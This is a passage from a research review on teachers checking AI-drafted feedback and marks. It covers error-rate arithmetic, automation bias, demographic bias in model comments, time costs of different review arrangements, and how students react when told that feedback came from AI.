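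A teacher who leaves a draft unchanged doesn't necessarily agree with it. Borchers and colleagues point out that the teacher may be short of time or find editing a nuisance. The draft's wording only moderately predicted whether a teacher would edit it, so other things must have influenced the decision.

The effort of editing could matter a good deal, because approving a comment takes one click and rewriting it might take a minute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. They weren't teachers, and labelling data is duller than reading students' work, but a feedback platform that makes editing awkward could plausibly have the same effect on even conscientious teachers.

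The same report calls this automation bias, meaning relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence against it. It finds that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so the 77.8% from Tutoria is a poor guide to what would happen on another platform. Drafts also vary in quality between tools. In the Washington state pilot that Tian and colleagues studied, 42% of the teachers surveyed said the AI's feedback was not useful, though only 13 answered.

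A trial at a large American university gives a more favourable picture of review. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports that 354 students on an introductory economics course were randomly assigned to feedback from teaching assistants working alone or from assistants who also saw AI suggestions. The suggestions covered each item in a detailed rubric, and the assistants could adopt, edit or dismiss them. Students whose assistants had AI help wrote better revised essays (d = 0.50) but did no better on a later test. The improvement was larger where assistants adopted more of the AI's suggestions for improving the essay.

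The assistants also said that the AI's mistakes were easy to detect and correct, and that its suggestions sometimes helped them find errors they had overlooked. The claim about overlooked errors is credible, because they could check it against the essay. Their claim that the AI's mistakes were easy to detect is weaker evidence, since they couldn't report mistakes they didn't notice. The 11 assistants had also won their posts competitively and practised applying the marking standards together, which is more preparation than most teachers get before they use a chatbot.

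### How many mistakes reach students

Three quantities determine how many faulty comments students receive after review. Let *e* be the share of AI drafts that contain a fault, *c* the share of those that the teacher corrects, and *i* the share of sound drafts that the teacher spoils, perhaps by misreading the essay or cutting a necessary explanation. Then:

delivered error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)i

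The first part of the sum covers faults that teachers miss, and the second covers faults that they introduce. Suppose a department reviews 1,000 draft comments, of which 10% are faulty. Teachers correct half of the faulty ones and introduce faults into 1% of the rest. Students then receive the 50 faulty comments that teachers missed and nine that teachers made faulty. The delivered error rate is 5.9%, down from 10% before review.

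The 10% is invented, but *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* gives a real value for *e* of 7%, from a mock statistics exam. If teachers had reviewed those comments and performed as in the example, the rate would have fallen to about 4.4%, and the average number of faulty comments per student from 2.4 to 1.5. Checking only the error-prone tasks would not have saved them much effort, because errors appeared in 25 of the 38.

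Review reduces the number of faulty comments only if teachers fix more drafts than they spoil, that is, if ec > (1 − e)i. This becomes harder as models improve. Suppose only 1% of drafts are faulty, and teachers fix and spoil drafts at the same rates as before. Out of 1,000 drafts, they fix five and spoil about ten, so students receive about 15 faulty comments instead of the ten they would have received without review. This calculation counts all faults equally, although some are worse than others. A teacher who stops one cruel or badly misleading comment may do more good than several clumsy edits do harm. Still, a better model won't necessarily improve the reviewed feedback by the same amount.

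Colleges can't learn *c* from how often their staff edit AI drafts, even though software can easily record that. In both imaginary departments below, staff edit 22.2% of drafts, the same share as the Tutoria teachers, and the AI gets 100 drafts in 1,000 wrong.

| Out of 1,000 drafts | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts corrected | 90 | 10 |
| Sound drafts spoiled | 9 | 9 |
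| Sound drafts changed harmlessly | 123 | 203 |
| Total drafts edited | 222 | 222 |
| Share of faulty drafts corrected (*c*) | 90% | 10% |
| Faulty comments that students receive | 19 | 99 |

Department B's teachers improve the style of good comments but miss most of the faulty ones. Its students receive about five times as many faulty comments as Department A's, yet the two departments would look identical in a record of edits.

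A very low edit rate is more informative. Teachers can't have corrected more drafts than they edited, so *c*, the share of faulty drafts they correct, can't be higher than the edit rate divided by *e*, the share of drafts that are faulty. If about 10% of a college's drafts are faulty but staff edit only 2% of all drafts, they correct at most a fifth of the faulty ones. The college would first need to estimate *e* by having someone independently judge a sample of drafts.

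The direct way to measure *c* is to plant faults and count how many survive. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) does this with students, to test whether they accept fewer bad suggestions if they have to justify their decisions in writing. Each student received eight AI suggestions on their own writing, four of which the researchers designed to be flawed in different ways, such as drawing an invalid conclusion from possible results. A researcher checked a random tenth of the AI's responses and found that 147 of 152 suggestions matched the design, so the flaws were mostly planted as intended.

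A department could adapt this by mixing a few comments with known faults into the drafts its staff review. It would have to tell staff that such checks happen, and remove any planted faults they approved before students saw the feedback. No published experiment seems to have tested teachers reviewing AI comments this way. The value of *c* for written feedback is therefore unknown, and the 50% in the example is only an illustration.

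### Bias that no single comment reveals

The formula works only if a teacher can look at a draft and tell whether it is faulty. Bias can be hard to detect this way, because each comment can be accurate even when the feedback as a whole treats students unequally. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had AI models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. They then asked for comments on the same essays again, adding a sentence to the request that said, for example, that the student was Black, was female, had a learning disability or was unmotivated.

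The models' comments changed with the description of the student. When told that a student was learning English, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs and vocabulary, and less about evidence and argument. Students described as high achievers got suggestions for developing their ideas, while those described as low achievers got short corrections. Comments for Black students contained more praise and less criticism of their evidence. Those for Hispanic students focused on family and correct English, and those for girls used words such as "love". For a student with a learning disability, the models tended to recommend shorter and simpler sentences.

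To measure the change, Tan and colleagues took the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each student description and calculated what share of the feedback those words made up. The share rose from 4.9% with no description to 8.7% for students described as English learners, and from 1.0% to 2.9% for students described as Black. Some increase was almost inevitable, because the researchers had picked the words for differing within the same sets of comments. The percentages are therefore better read as a description of the change than as independent proof of it. The patterns for learning needs and motivation were fairly stable between the two essay topics, with 63% to 72% of the top words in common. For race and gender, the overlap was only 24% to 38%, although many of the words that didn't match had similar meanings.

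The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B, all of which are now old. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*, notes that the study left out the newest models. These might do better, but they would need to be tested. The effects were much smaller and less consistent when the model saw only a name that suggested the student's race or gender. The main risk therefore comes from tools that receive explicit information about students, whether from a teacher or from school records.

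A teacher who reviews AI comments one at a time has almost no chance of noticing that they depend on how the student was described to the model. Suppose a girl who is learning English has misspelt "technology", and the AI's draft tells her the correct spelling. The comment is true and useful, so her teacher approves it. He can't see that the model might have commented on her evidence instead if it hadn't known she was learning English. Reading the whole class's feedback together would help a little, but every student has written a different essay, so he still couldn't tell whether the description or the essay had caused a difference in the feedback. Tan and colleagues needed about 300 essays for each description before their word lists stabilised.

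Teachers may also share the bias. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers overpraised students from minority groups and held back criticism, sometimes for fear of seeming racist. If an AI draft does the same, the teacher may see it as ordinary politeness.

Some differences in feedback are fair. An English learner may want more help with grammar, and Tan and colleagues accept that adapting feedback to a student can be better than ignoring who she is. They also counted words and did not measure whether the comments led to worse revisions. But the essays were identical, so a student who received mostly spelling corrections missed advice on her argument that another student would have received for the same work. Her teacher should at least know that the tool varied its feedback in this way.

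The check has to happen before the tool reaches a classroom. A school or supplier could run the same essays through it with different descriptions of the student and compare the results. Teachers can also control what they tell it. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, told Sparks that she leaves out personal context and gives the tool her rubric and a writing goal, such as helping a student who usually writes one to three sentences to write four or five. The tool still adapts its feedback to the student, based on the student's writing.

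### Trials of training and explanations

If teachers miss errors, a school might train them to check more carefully, or it might choose a tool that explains its judgements. There do not yet seem to be any results from 2026 showing that either helps teachers catch more of an AI's mistakes. The team that ran the Greek experiment has registered three more trials, two of which test these remedies directly.

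*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a planned trial of explanations in which 1,500 teachers would mark several short pieces of work. Teachers would see no suggestion, an AI mark, or the same mark with a one-sentence reason and some context about the task. The group with no suggestion would provide the comparison that the Greek experiment lacked. Some of the AI's marks would be right and others wrong, so the researchers could distinguish teachers who spot errors from those who reject AI advice in general. A plausible explanation could make things worse by persuading a teacher to accept a wrong mark that would have looked odd by itself.

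*Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a planned eight-week course for 1,200 teachers. Half would start straight away and half later. The early group would spend five weeks learning to use AI for work such as lesson planning. For the last three weeks, half of this group would learn to check AI output for errors and bias, while the others learned about digital tools that don't use AI. At each stage, teachers would also mark work with AI suggestions of varying strictness.

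This design can separate the effect of training teachers to check AI from the effect of general practice in using it. This matters because the technologically confident teachers in the Greek experiment were among those who deferred to the AI's harsh mark. A course that only made teachers more comfortable with AI might make them defer more, and the survey after the fifth week could detect this.

*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial of bias in teachers' marking. The researchers planned to give 3,000 teachers a real handwritten script with different student names attached. A third would mark without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. The trial should show whether AI reduces or increases any difference in marks between the names. Tan and colleagues could not test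 this because no teachers took part in their study.

The three trials were due to finish between January and July 2026, but none of the registrations reports results. In August, Monash Business School described the training programme as still in development. Megalokonomou said there that a general warning about AI is not enough, and that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and the training trial should test part of it. But all three trials check oversight using marks, so even a clear success wouldn't show that a trained teacher would notice when an AI's criticism contradicts what an essay says.

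## Ways of arranging review and the time they take

Teachers may save little time if they read every essay before checking the AI's comments on it. Skipping the reading saves far more time, but leaves them with no good way to tell whether the comments are right.

Williamson expects "no efficiency gain" in exam marking if AI proposes every mark and a person reviews every response. She also warns that reviewers may anchor on the AI's mark or approve it uncritically. Once an examiner has read an answer, recording a mark takes seconds, so AI can save almost no time. It could save more on comments, which a teacher still has to write after reading an essay.

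Jisc's pilot in colleges and universities let participants arrange AI marking and feedback largely as they liked, provided a person kept oversight. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes a risk that this person glances over the work and the AI's feedback before clicking "next". Participants had joined the pilot to reduce their workload, and there seemed little point in using AI if they had to put serious effort into reviewing both. In May 2026, Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* reported that, on the initial results, AI marking with human oversight may not save academics any time in the long run.

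### Where the minutes go

In an invented example, a teacher takes 8 minutes to read an essay and 6 to write comments on it. If AI drafts the comments, he takes 2 minutes to check the draft and, in 40% of cases, another 3 minutes to fix it. Fixing adds an average of 1.2 minutes per essay, so checking and fixing together take 3.2 minutes, compared with 6 for writing the comments himself.

| | Reading | Writing | Checking | Fixing | Total minutes |
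|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 6 | – | – | 14.0 |
| AI draft, teacher reads the essay | 8 | – | 2 | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| AI draft, teacher skips the essay | – | – | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Full review saves 2.8 minutes per essay, or 20%. Skipping the essay saves 10.8 minutes, or 77%, and about three-quarters of that saving comes from not reading it. For a class of 60, full review reduces the total time from 14 hours to 11.2 hours, and skipping the essays reduces it to 3.2 hours.

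Even a flawless AI draft that needed no checking would save this teacher only the 6 minutes he spends writing, or 43% of his feedback time. If his college reported a 70% cut, he would have to be reading less of his students' work.

Full review saves time only if checking and fixing a draft take less time than writing the comments. In the example, the saving disappears once checking takes 4.8 minutes. A draft as long as some of those in OpRaise's study could easily take that long to check against an essay. The saving is also a smaller share of the work when essays are longer. The union officer estimated 13 minutes to read 3,000 words and five to type the comments. With those times, the same checking and fixing would save 1.8 minutes out of 18, or 10%.

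The teacher also has to prepare the rubric, upload the essays and deal with complaints about mistakes. In the example, full review of 60 essays saves 2 hours 48 minutes, so an afternoon of preparation could use up the whole saving unless he can reuse the work with other classes. Williamson argues that an evaluation should count costs throughout the marking process, including those of investigating errors.

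### Taking notes before seeing the draft

In the simplest form of review, the teacher opens the essay and the AI's comments together. Jisc found that educators had trouble keeping their own judgement separate when the AI's feedback looked like a complete evaluation. It reports more success with what it calls dual marking, a form of parallel marking that works roughly like this:

1. The teacher reads the essay and makes notes.
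2. She opens the AI's draft and compares it with her notes.
3. She gives the software her notes on both the essay and the draft.
4. The software writes a second draft, which she checks before releasing it.

The notes and the second draft both take time. In the invented example, if the notes take one minute and the teacher then fixes a single draft by hand, as before, the total rises from 11.2 to 12.2 minutes. If she instead asks for a second draft, spends another 2 minutes checking it and finds nothing left to fix, the total is 13 minutes. That is only a minute less than working without AI, and it excludes the time she spends telling the software what was wrong with the first draft.

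To save time, Jisc advises teachers to limit their notes to the overall effectiveness of the work and a few features that stand out. The AI then analyses whether the work meets each criterion and writes the detailed feedback. However, models sometimes applied criteria wrongly, even with explicit rubrics for handwritten mathematics. A teacher might accept that risk for a practice essay. For summative work, the City & Guilds rule would require her to check the criteria herself, which would reduce the time saved.

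In a more limited arrangement, the AI writes up the teacher's notes without judging the essay, much as Nanayakkara uses it for his spoken observations at Imperial. The main risk is then that the AI misstates what the teacher meant. Checking for this should be quicker and more reliable, because the teacher has just made the notes and can usually spot an error without going back to the essay. Jisc seems to have moved towards favouring this arrangement. According to Student Voice AI, a Jisc report of 3 November that brings together the pilot's evidence describes the strongest uses as bounded tasks that leave judgement to the educator, such as expanding educators' notes and structuring feedback.

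Williamson notes that using AI as a second marker for exams avoids anchoring and could help to monitor markers. But it can't reduce the amount of marking, because a person still marks every response and someone must also settle any large discrepancies. An organisation would have to check whether these discrepancies were more common for some groups of students than others.

### What happened to teachers' time in two trials

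In the economics trial described earlier, teaching assistants reviewed AI suggestions in FeedbackWriter, a system built at the University of Michigan. For each of about 35 rubric items, the system highlights the relevant sentences in the essay, assesses whether the student has met the criterion and suggests a comment. The comment box starts empty, so the student receives only what an assistant puts in it. Assistants said they usually made their own judgement before consulting the AI's.

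*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports that assistants spent about as long on each essay with the AI as without it, but wrote much more feedback, averaging 286 words per essay with the AI and 157 without it. On first drafts of the second assignment, they gave about 15 comments with the AI and 7.5 without it. The AI seems to have made each comment quicker to produce, and the assistants used the time saved to give more comments.

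The assistants still described the AI as time-saving, and one said feedback was "much quicker" with it. They may have meant that each comment took less effort, which would be consistent with the records. But a college that only asked staff whether AI saved time could wrongly conclude that it had freed hours for other work.

The students' better revised essays suggest that they used the extra feedback. However, the researchers scored those essays with the same AI procedure that had generated the suggestions. If the AI wrongly marked a point as missing, its feedback could lead the student to add that point and so raise her score. A human expert who checked 60 essays agreed with the AI on 84.6% of rubric items, so the scores have some validity, but errors shared by the feedback and the scoring may have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers also assigned each kind of feedback to whole classes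 rather than individual students. There were only 11 classes, each with its own assistant, though every class switched to a different kind of feedback for the second assignment.

Students in the trial did no better on the later test, so the trial doesn't support the researcher Xu Wang's claim that such AI can help students "learn more effectively". France (2026) quotes the claim in *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential*, the university's own article about the trial.

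Assistants overturned an average of 4.7 AI judgements per first draft on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which they had refined with the instructors. The assistants are less likely to have grown complacent, because the classes had switched and those who used the AI on the second assignment had not used it on the first. Time spent on a rubric can therefore reduce the time spent correcting drafts, especially in courses that set the same assignment every year.

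In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested AI-drafted comments in an undergraduate machine learning course where written comments were optional and teaching assistants had rarely written them. The trial included 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. Assistants graded each answer, then clicked a button to mark it as graded. For a randomly chosen half of the answers, an AI draft then appeared, which the assistant could send, edit or ignore.

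The drafts raised the share of answers that received comments by 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.0). They also added about 40 characters of feedback per answer, counting answers without comments as zero. Students rated the comments they received as equally useful in both conditions, at about 3.5 out of 5.

Assistants took 0.29 seconds longer per character with a draft, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.39 seconds less to 0.97 seconds more. Since they wrote more characters at about the same pace, they probably spent more time on feedback in total. Assistants saw 1,410 drafts and used about 250. Because this figure covers only answers that received comments, it leaves out most of the time they spent reading drafts and deciding not to comment.

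Whether this counts as a success depends on what feedback students would otherwise have received. If most answers on a course get no comments, more comments of the same rated usefulness are a real gain. A department that already comments on every answer would not benefit in this way, and neither trial gives it much reason to expect its staff to spend fewer hours on feedback.

The Princeton assistants also lost interest. Among answers that had a draft and received comments, the share in which they used the draft fell from 60% on the first homework to 34% on the fourth. Some assistants mentioned growing workloads, and one thought they would need an incentive to keep going, such as automatic grading of half the questions. Automatic grading would save time, but again by having people read less of the students' work.

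Showing the draft after grading also gave assistants a chance to catch their own mistakes. They said they would have lowered the grade after reading the draft in 3.9% of cases, or about 55 answers. One reported going back to an answer and finding a missed error. Nobody independently checked whether the lower grades were right, so the draft may have led some assistants to reject a correct grade.

### Reusing the teacher's own comments

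Graide, a tool in Jisc's pilot, reduces teachers' writing without using a large language model. According to Jisc, the software looks for patterns linking features of students' work to the comments a teacher has already given. When similar work comes up, it recommends feedback based on those comments, and the teacher checks that it fits.

If 20 students in a class of 60 forget to convert units, the teacher could explain the mistake once and approve the same explanation for the other 19. She already knows what the comment means and presumably agrees with it, so she only has to decide whether it applies, though she still has to look at each answer. If her explanation was wrong, the software could repeat the error in the other students' feedback.

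This should work best where many students make the same mistakes. Williamson reports that systems which match new answers to ones already marked have been very successful where marks depend on whether an answer includes specific concepts. The eyewitness essay is a harder case, since each of the 60 students could make a different mistake, and a comment on one student's argument may not make sense when applied to another's.

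The Michigan assistants could also reuse comments from earlier semesters, which made up 22% of their feedback, compared with 51% for AI suggestions. According to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, the assistants trusted the old comments because instructors had approved them, but often found the AI's clearer and more specific. Reused comments showed no link with better revisions, unlike the AI's suggestions for improvement. But the assistants chose which comments to use, so this doesn't prove that the AI's comments worked better.

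### Reviewing only some of the drafts

A teacher who can't read everything could review a random sample. Reading 12 of the 60 essays and reviewing the draft comments on them would take about 2 hours 15 minutes, less than checking all 60 sets of comments without reading any essays. But the other 48 students would receive comments that nobody had checked.

Sampling removes few errors directly. Suppose six of the 60 drafts contain a serious fault. A random sample of 12 would include about one faulty draft on average, and about a quarter of such samples would include none. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how often the tool makes mistakes and for finding faults that affect many students. A department would do better to pool samples from several classes for both purposes.

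It also needs to decide in advance what to do when it finds a fault. Williamson asks whether one inappropriate mark in a sample should lead to re-marking every response. If people re-mark only the responses they believe are affected, some students get a human mark while others keep the AI's, and the standards may differ slightly. For practice work, a teacher could simply tell the whole class that the AI had misunderstood a criterion.

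A targeted check would be more efficient if software could identify which drafts needed attention. Borchers and colleagues trained models to predict from an AI draft's wording whether a teacher on the Tutoria platform would edit it. They tested the models on teachers whose drafts they had not used in training.

The best model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.75. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen draft that a teacher edited than to a randomly chosen one that a teacher left alone. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.77, so the model may have been only slightly better than guessing.

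Once a school sets a cut-off, a model that ranks drafts reasonably well can still miss many that teachers would edit. The model classified 82% of drafts correctly, but 78% of all drafts in the study went out unedited, so always predicting "no edit" would have been nearly as accurate. If the test drafts had the same share of edits as the full set, the published accuracy figures imply that the model caught only about a third of the drafts that teachers edited.

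Even a perfect version would predict which comments teachers edit, not which comments are wrong. Since the Tutoria teachers edited mostly to shorten, a model trained on their edits would tend to send long, accurate explanations to a teacher for review and let short, wrong comments through. Borchers and colleagues suggest adding information such as the student's answer and the type of error. That could help, but a model meant to find faulty comments should also be trained on drafts that someone has independently checked for faults.

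Teachers can also review the cases that the AI tags as low-confidence. *Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) describes a marking system for primary school mathematics that provides such tags. Several AI components draw up a rubric, mark each answer independently, settle disagreements and tag the result as high or low confidence. On 2,000 answers from pupils in Singapore, the system's marks agreed very closely with those teachers had settled on. In a separate study with 14 teachers, the confidence tags and the format of the explanations influenced whether teachers left the marking to the AI.

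But Uma and colleagues cite earlier research in which 22% of an AI's wrong scores carried high confidence. If a school reviewed only low-confidence cases from such a system, teachers would not see 22 of every 100 errors and would probably miss some of the other 78. The Singapore system may do better, but it marks short mathematics answers using detailed guidelines, so its results provide little evidence about whether an AI would report low confidence when it had misread a paragraph about stress.

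Teachers could also check some kinds of comment more closely than others. The Michigan assistants preferred an AI that erred on the strict side, because they found it easier to correct an unfair criticism than to notice undeserved approval. One worried that if the AI called something good when it wasn't, "I might skip over something". Students also have less reason to question praise, so a teacher with little time might check the favourable comments first. But that teacher couldn't safely ignore the criticisms, because the Greek teachers left much of an overly harsh mark in place. The Michigan assistants had the advantage of seeing each criticism beside the relevant sentences.

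### Does reviewed feedback beat unreviewed feedback?

The most relevant test would give some students teacher-reviewed AI comments and others unreviewed comments from the same tool. Mahinpei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pahi and colleagues in which feedback from teaching assistants working with AI outperformed feedback from either alone. They also cite experiments in which students learned more from human tutors supported by AI than from AI tutors alone. Those experiments are weaker evidence for review because a tutor can talk to the student and do much more than approve or edit a comment.

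Neither the Michigan nor the Princeton trial included a group that received AI feedback alone. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* acknowledges that unreviewed AI is more attractive if saving time is the priority, since its own system saved none. It argues for review partly because assistants overturned 11.3% of the AI's judgements. With 35 rubric items per essay, that is about four per essay, though the number varied a good deal between assignments.

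In the same trial, the assistants overturned 11.3% of the AI's judgements, while the expert who checked 60 essays disagreed with the AI on 15.4% of rubric items. If the expert was right and those essays were typical, the assistants corrected at most about 73% of the wrong judgements, and fewer if some of those they overturned had been correct. A teacher who had less preparation and used a general-purpose chatbot might well correct a smaller share.

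Borchers and colleagues recommend classroom experiments that compare edited and unedited AI feedback. Such experiments should record teachers' time as well as students' progress. In the invented example, reading all 60 essays takes eight hours more than checking only the feedback drafts. If six drafts contain a serious fault, and reading the essays lets the teacher catch five of them instead of two, three fewer students receive bad advice. A department might reasonably spend the extra eight hours on dissertations but not on weekly practice paragraphs.

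## What disclosure does to trust, effort and learning

Students usually think less of feedback once they learn that AI wrote it. It is much less clear whether they also use it less. Experiments so far have not shown that knowing the source helps students tell good comments from bad ones.

A source effect is a change in how students rate or use feedback that comes only from knowing who or what wrote it. Comparing a teacher's comments with an AI's can't measure this, because the comments differ as well as the source. Researchers have mostly used two designs to isolate the effect.

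### Revealing the source and assigning labels

In a before-and-after study, students rate comments without knowing who wrote them, then rate them again after the researchers reveal the source. This shows how honest disclosure changes students' opinions of comments they have already judged. But students who rate a comment again just after learning that AI wrote it may guess that the researchers expect them to change their minds. They also usually see human and AI comments side by side, which rarely happens on a real course. And because every student learns the source, the study has no uninformed group whose later work could be compared with theirs.

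In a random-label experiment, all students receive the same feedback, but the researchers tell some that a teacher wrote it and others that an AI did. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference. The design can test how the label affects students' revisions as well as their ratings of the feedback. However, one of the labels is false, and some students may not believe it. The design also compares an AI label with a human label, whereas a teacher who has used AI chooses between disclosing it and saying nothing. Students who are told nothing will probably assume that their teacher wrote the comments, but nobody has told them so.

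### How ratings change

*AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024) reports a large before-and-after study at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback* (2024), students saw no difference in quality or friendliness between AI and human feedback while the source was hidden. Once they knew the source, they either lowered their rating of the AI's feedback or raised their rating of the human's. Before being told, 274 of the 457 participants (60%) had guessed the source correctly, compared with about half expected by chance.

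Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, borrowed the procedure and added a third kind of feedback. They recruited 91 psychology undergraduates at a British university and analysed the responses of 82. The students saw three short comments on an answer to a statistics question and rated each from 1 to 5. A teaching assistant wrote one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another, and the third, co-produced comment was Claude's rewrite of the teaching assistant's.

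| Average rating, source hidden → source shown | Objectivity | Usefulness | Genuineness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.11 → 4.01 | 4.12 → 4.03 | 4.11 → 3.67 |
| Co-produced | 4.07 → 4.08 | 4.03 → 3.99 | 3.82 → 3.84 |
| Teaching assistant | 3.31 → 3.39 | 3.17 → 3.25 | 3.19 → 3.32 |

When the source was hidden, students preferred both kinds of AI-assisted comment to the teaching assistant's. After students learned the source, the only significant change was that they rated the AI's comments as less genuine (a score combining "authentic" and "sincere"), though still above the assistant's. Students found the AI's comments more useful, but when asked about the sources themselves, they rated teaching assistants (4.18) as far more credible than AI (3.28), with co-produced feedback at 4.04.

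The result for co-produced feedback is encouraging for teachers who use AI to polish their own comments, as Nanayakkara does at Imperial. It is weaker evidence about the arrangement that most review rules describe, in which AI writes the draft and a teacher approves it. Students may feel differently about a comment that a teacher approved but didn't write.

The students' preference for AI when they didn't know the source may also reflect rushed human feedback, since each assistant marked about 30 assignments a week. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (Liu, Simion and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in three computing courses where students didn't know who had written the comments. In the two large courses, only 15% and 24% of students liked the human comments best. In a writing course with 13 students, all seven who took part preferred the instructor's.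 A department whose teachers write excellent comments therefore shouldn't expect its students to give the same ratings as those in Zhang and colleagues' study.

*GenAI or Teacher?*, presented at an American education conference in April 2026, found the EPFL pattern again among 73 university students. They rated AI and teacher feedback about equally at first, then rated the teacher's higher and the AI's lower once they learned the source. Students with more AI literacy, and especially those with more feedback literacy (roughly, skill in understanding and using feedback), rated the AI's comments more favourably. This correlation doesn't show that teaching either skill would change students' ratings.

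Students may be put off by feedback just from imagining that AI wrote it. In *Feedback on Feedback*, Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025) gave some trainee teachers at a German university comments from their teacher and gave others comments from a language model. The two groups viewed their feedback similarly, apart from complaints that some of the AI's comments were repetitive. But when the researchers asked students to suppose that their feedback was automated, many reacted against it. The study was small, and people's predictions of how they would feel are weaker evidence than their reactions to actually being told that AI wrote their feedback.

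In experiments that randomly label feedback as human or AI, students generally rate it more highly when it is labeled human. In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, 282 American college students received the same message with one of the two labels. Those who saw the human label found the message more useful, easier to act on and more relevant to them. They also thought its author had invested more in them, and this impression statistically accounted for the differences in how useful and how easy to act on they found the message.

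*Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, a 2026 preprint, describes a smaller experiment with 52 advanced learners of Chinese. The group whose feedback was labelled as a teacher's rated it higher on all seven scales, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The preprint nonetheless concludes that students were biased against AI. With so few students, the ratings are compatible with a bias but don't establish one.

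Students don't always trust a source less when they believe it is an AI. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, review earlier label experiments. In some, students considered a supposed AI more trustworthy than a person, particularly in its expertise, while in others they preferred the supposed person. In the paper's own experiment, 27 computing students had two text-based tutoring sessions with the same human tutor but believed that one was with an AI. Their median ratings of support, connection and enjoyment were higher for the session they believed was with a human, though no difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could really care about them.

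Genuineness, investment and care all concern the person behind the comment, which suggests that an AI label mainly changes whether a student thinks anybody took trouble over her work. If so, a truthful notice that her teacher read the essay and decided which AI comments to keep might avoid much of the loss. The evidence is still indirect, because Zhang and colleagues' co-produced comments began with a person rather than with AI.

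### How students revise

A student can dislike a comment and still act on it. The 282 American students rated the human-labelled feedback more highly, but the experiment found no significant difference in how much they engaged with revising. The learners of Chinese who thought an AI had written their feedback made significantly more changes to their essays (p = 0.017), mostly by replacing words or passages, but the preprint's abstract doesn't report whether the essays improved. The preprint suggests these learners may have felt less judged. Some of the students Vu and colleagues interviewed likewise said that a human tutor made them anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions.

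In an older experiment by Lipnevich and Smith, which Vu and colleagues describe, students received detailed feedback on their essays and believed it came from either an instructor or a computer. The supposed source made little difference to their performance.

Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, also found a gap between ratings and revisions, but they did not label the feedback by source. They gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson, each with one of 30 comments on it. Ten comments came from experts, ten from fellow students and ten from ChatGPT-4. The trainees guessed who had written their comment, rated it, and rewrote the goal.

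Only 36% of trainees who received an AI comment recognised it as AI, close to the third expected by chance. Those who thought it came from a fellow student rated it 1.22 points more useful, on a ten-point scale, than those who knew it was AI. The quality of the comment, as scored by the researchers, predicted how many of its suggestions trainees carried out, but their own ratings and whether they had identified the source did not.

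This is limited evidence about disclosure because the trainees formed their own beliefs about the source, and some may have decided that a comment was AI-written because they disliked it. The researchers also told them to carry out the comment's suggestions and not their own ideas, so distrust had little chance to affect the revision, whereas a student who reads a labelled comment on her own essay can ignore it. The analysis of revisions covered only 160 of the 273 trainees.

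### When students doubt the human label

The number and quality of revisions don't show how hard students worked. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, measured effort more directly in an experiment at the MIT Media Lab. They recruited 150 adults online for a four-part tutorial on making pictures with code, and left out two who submitted none. The remaining 148 had an average age of 37. After each part, Claude Sonnet 4 commented on the participant's program, using the same instructions for everyone. The comments differed because the programs did.

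The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. Two groups received feedback labelled as AI, one after five seconds and the other after a minute. The third also waited a minute, but was meant to believe that a human teaching assistant had written the comments. Separating the label from the wait matters because AI feedback usually arrives faster than a person's, and the delay itself could change how people work.

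Afterwards, 23 of the 50 people in the human-label group (46%) said they hadn't believed the label, and the main analysis excluded them. The other 27, who believed it or weren't sure, spent 28% longer on each part than people who had waited as long for feedback labelled as AI (an average of 948 seconds versus 741; d = 0.61, p = 0.013). This difference missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing five outcomes. The 27 people's programs were not significantly longer or more complex. Waiting one minute for feedback did lead to more complex programs than getting it instantly, and that result met the threshold (d = 0.55, p = 0.008).

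People who didn't believe the human label spent less time on the task (d = 0.70) and wrote shorter (d = 0.82) and less complex (d = 0.77) programs than people who were told their feedback came from AI and waited equally long for it. About a quarter of the disbelievers said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups.

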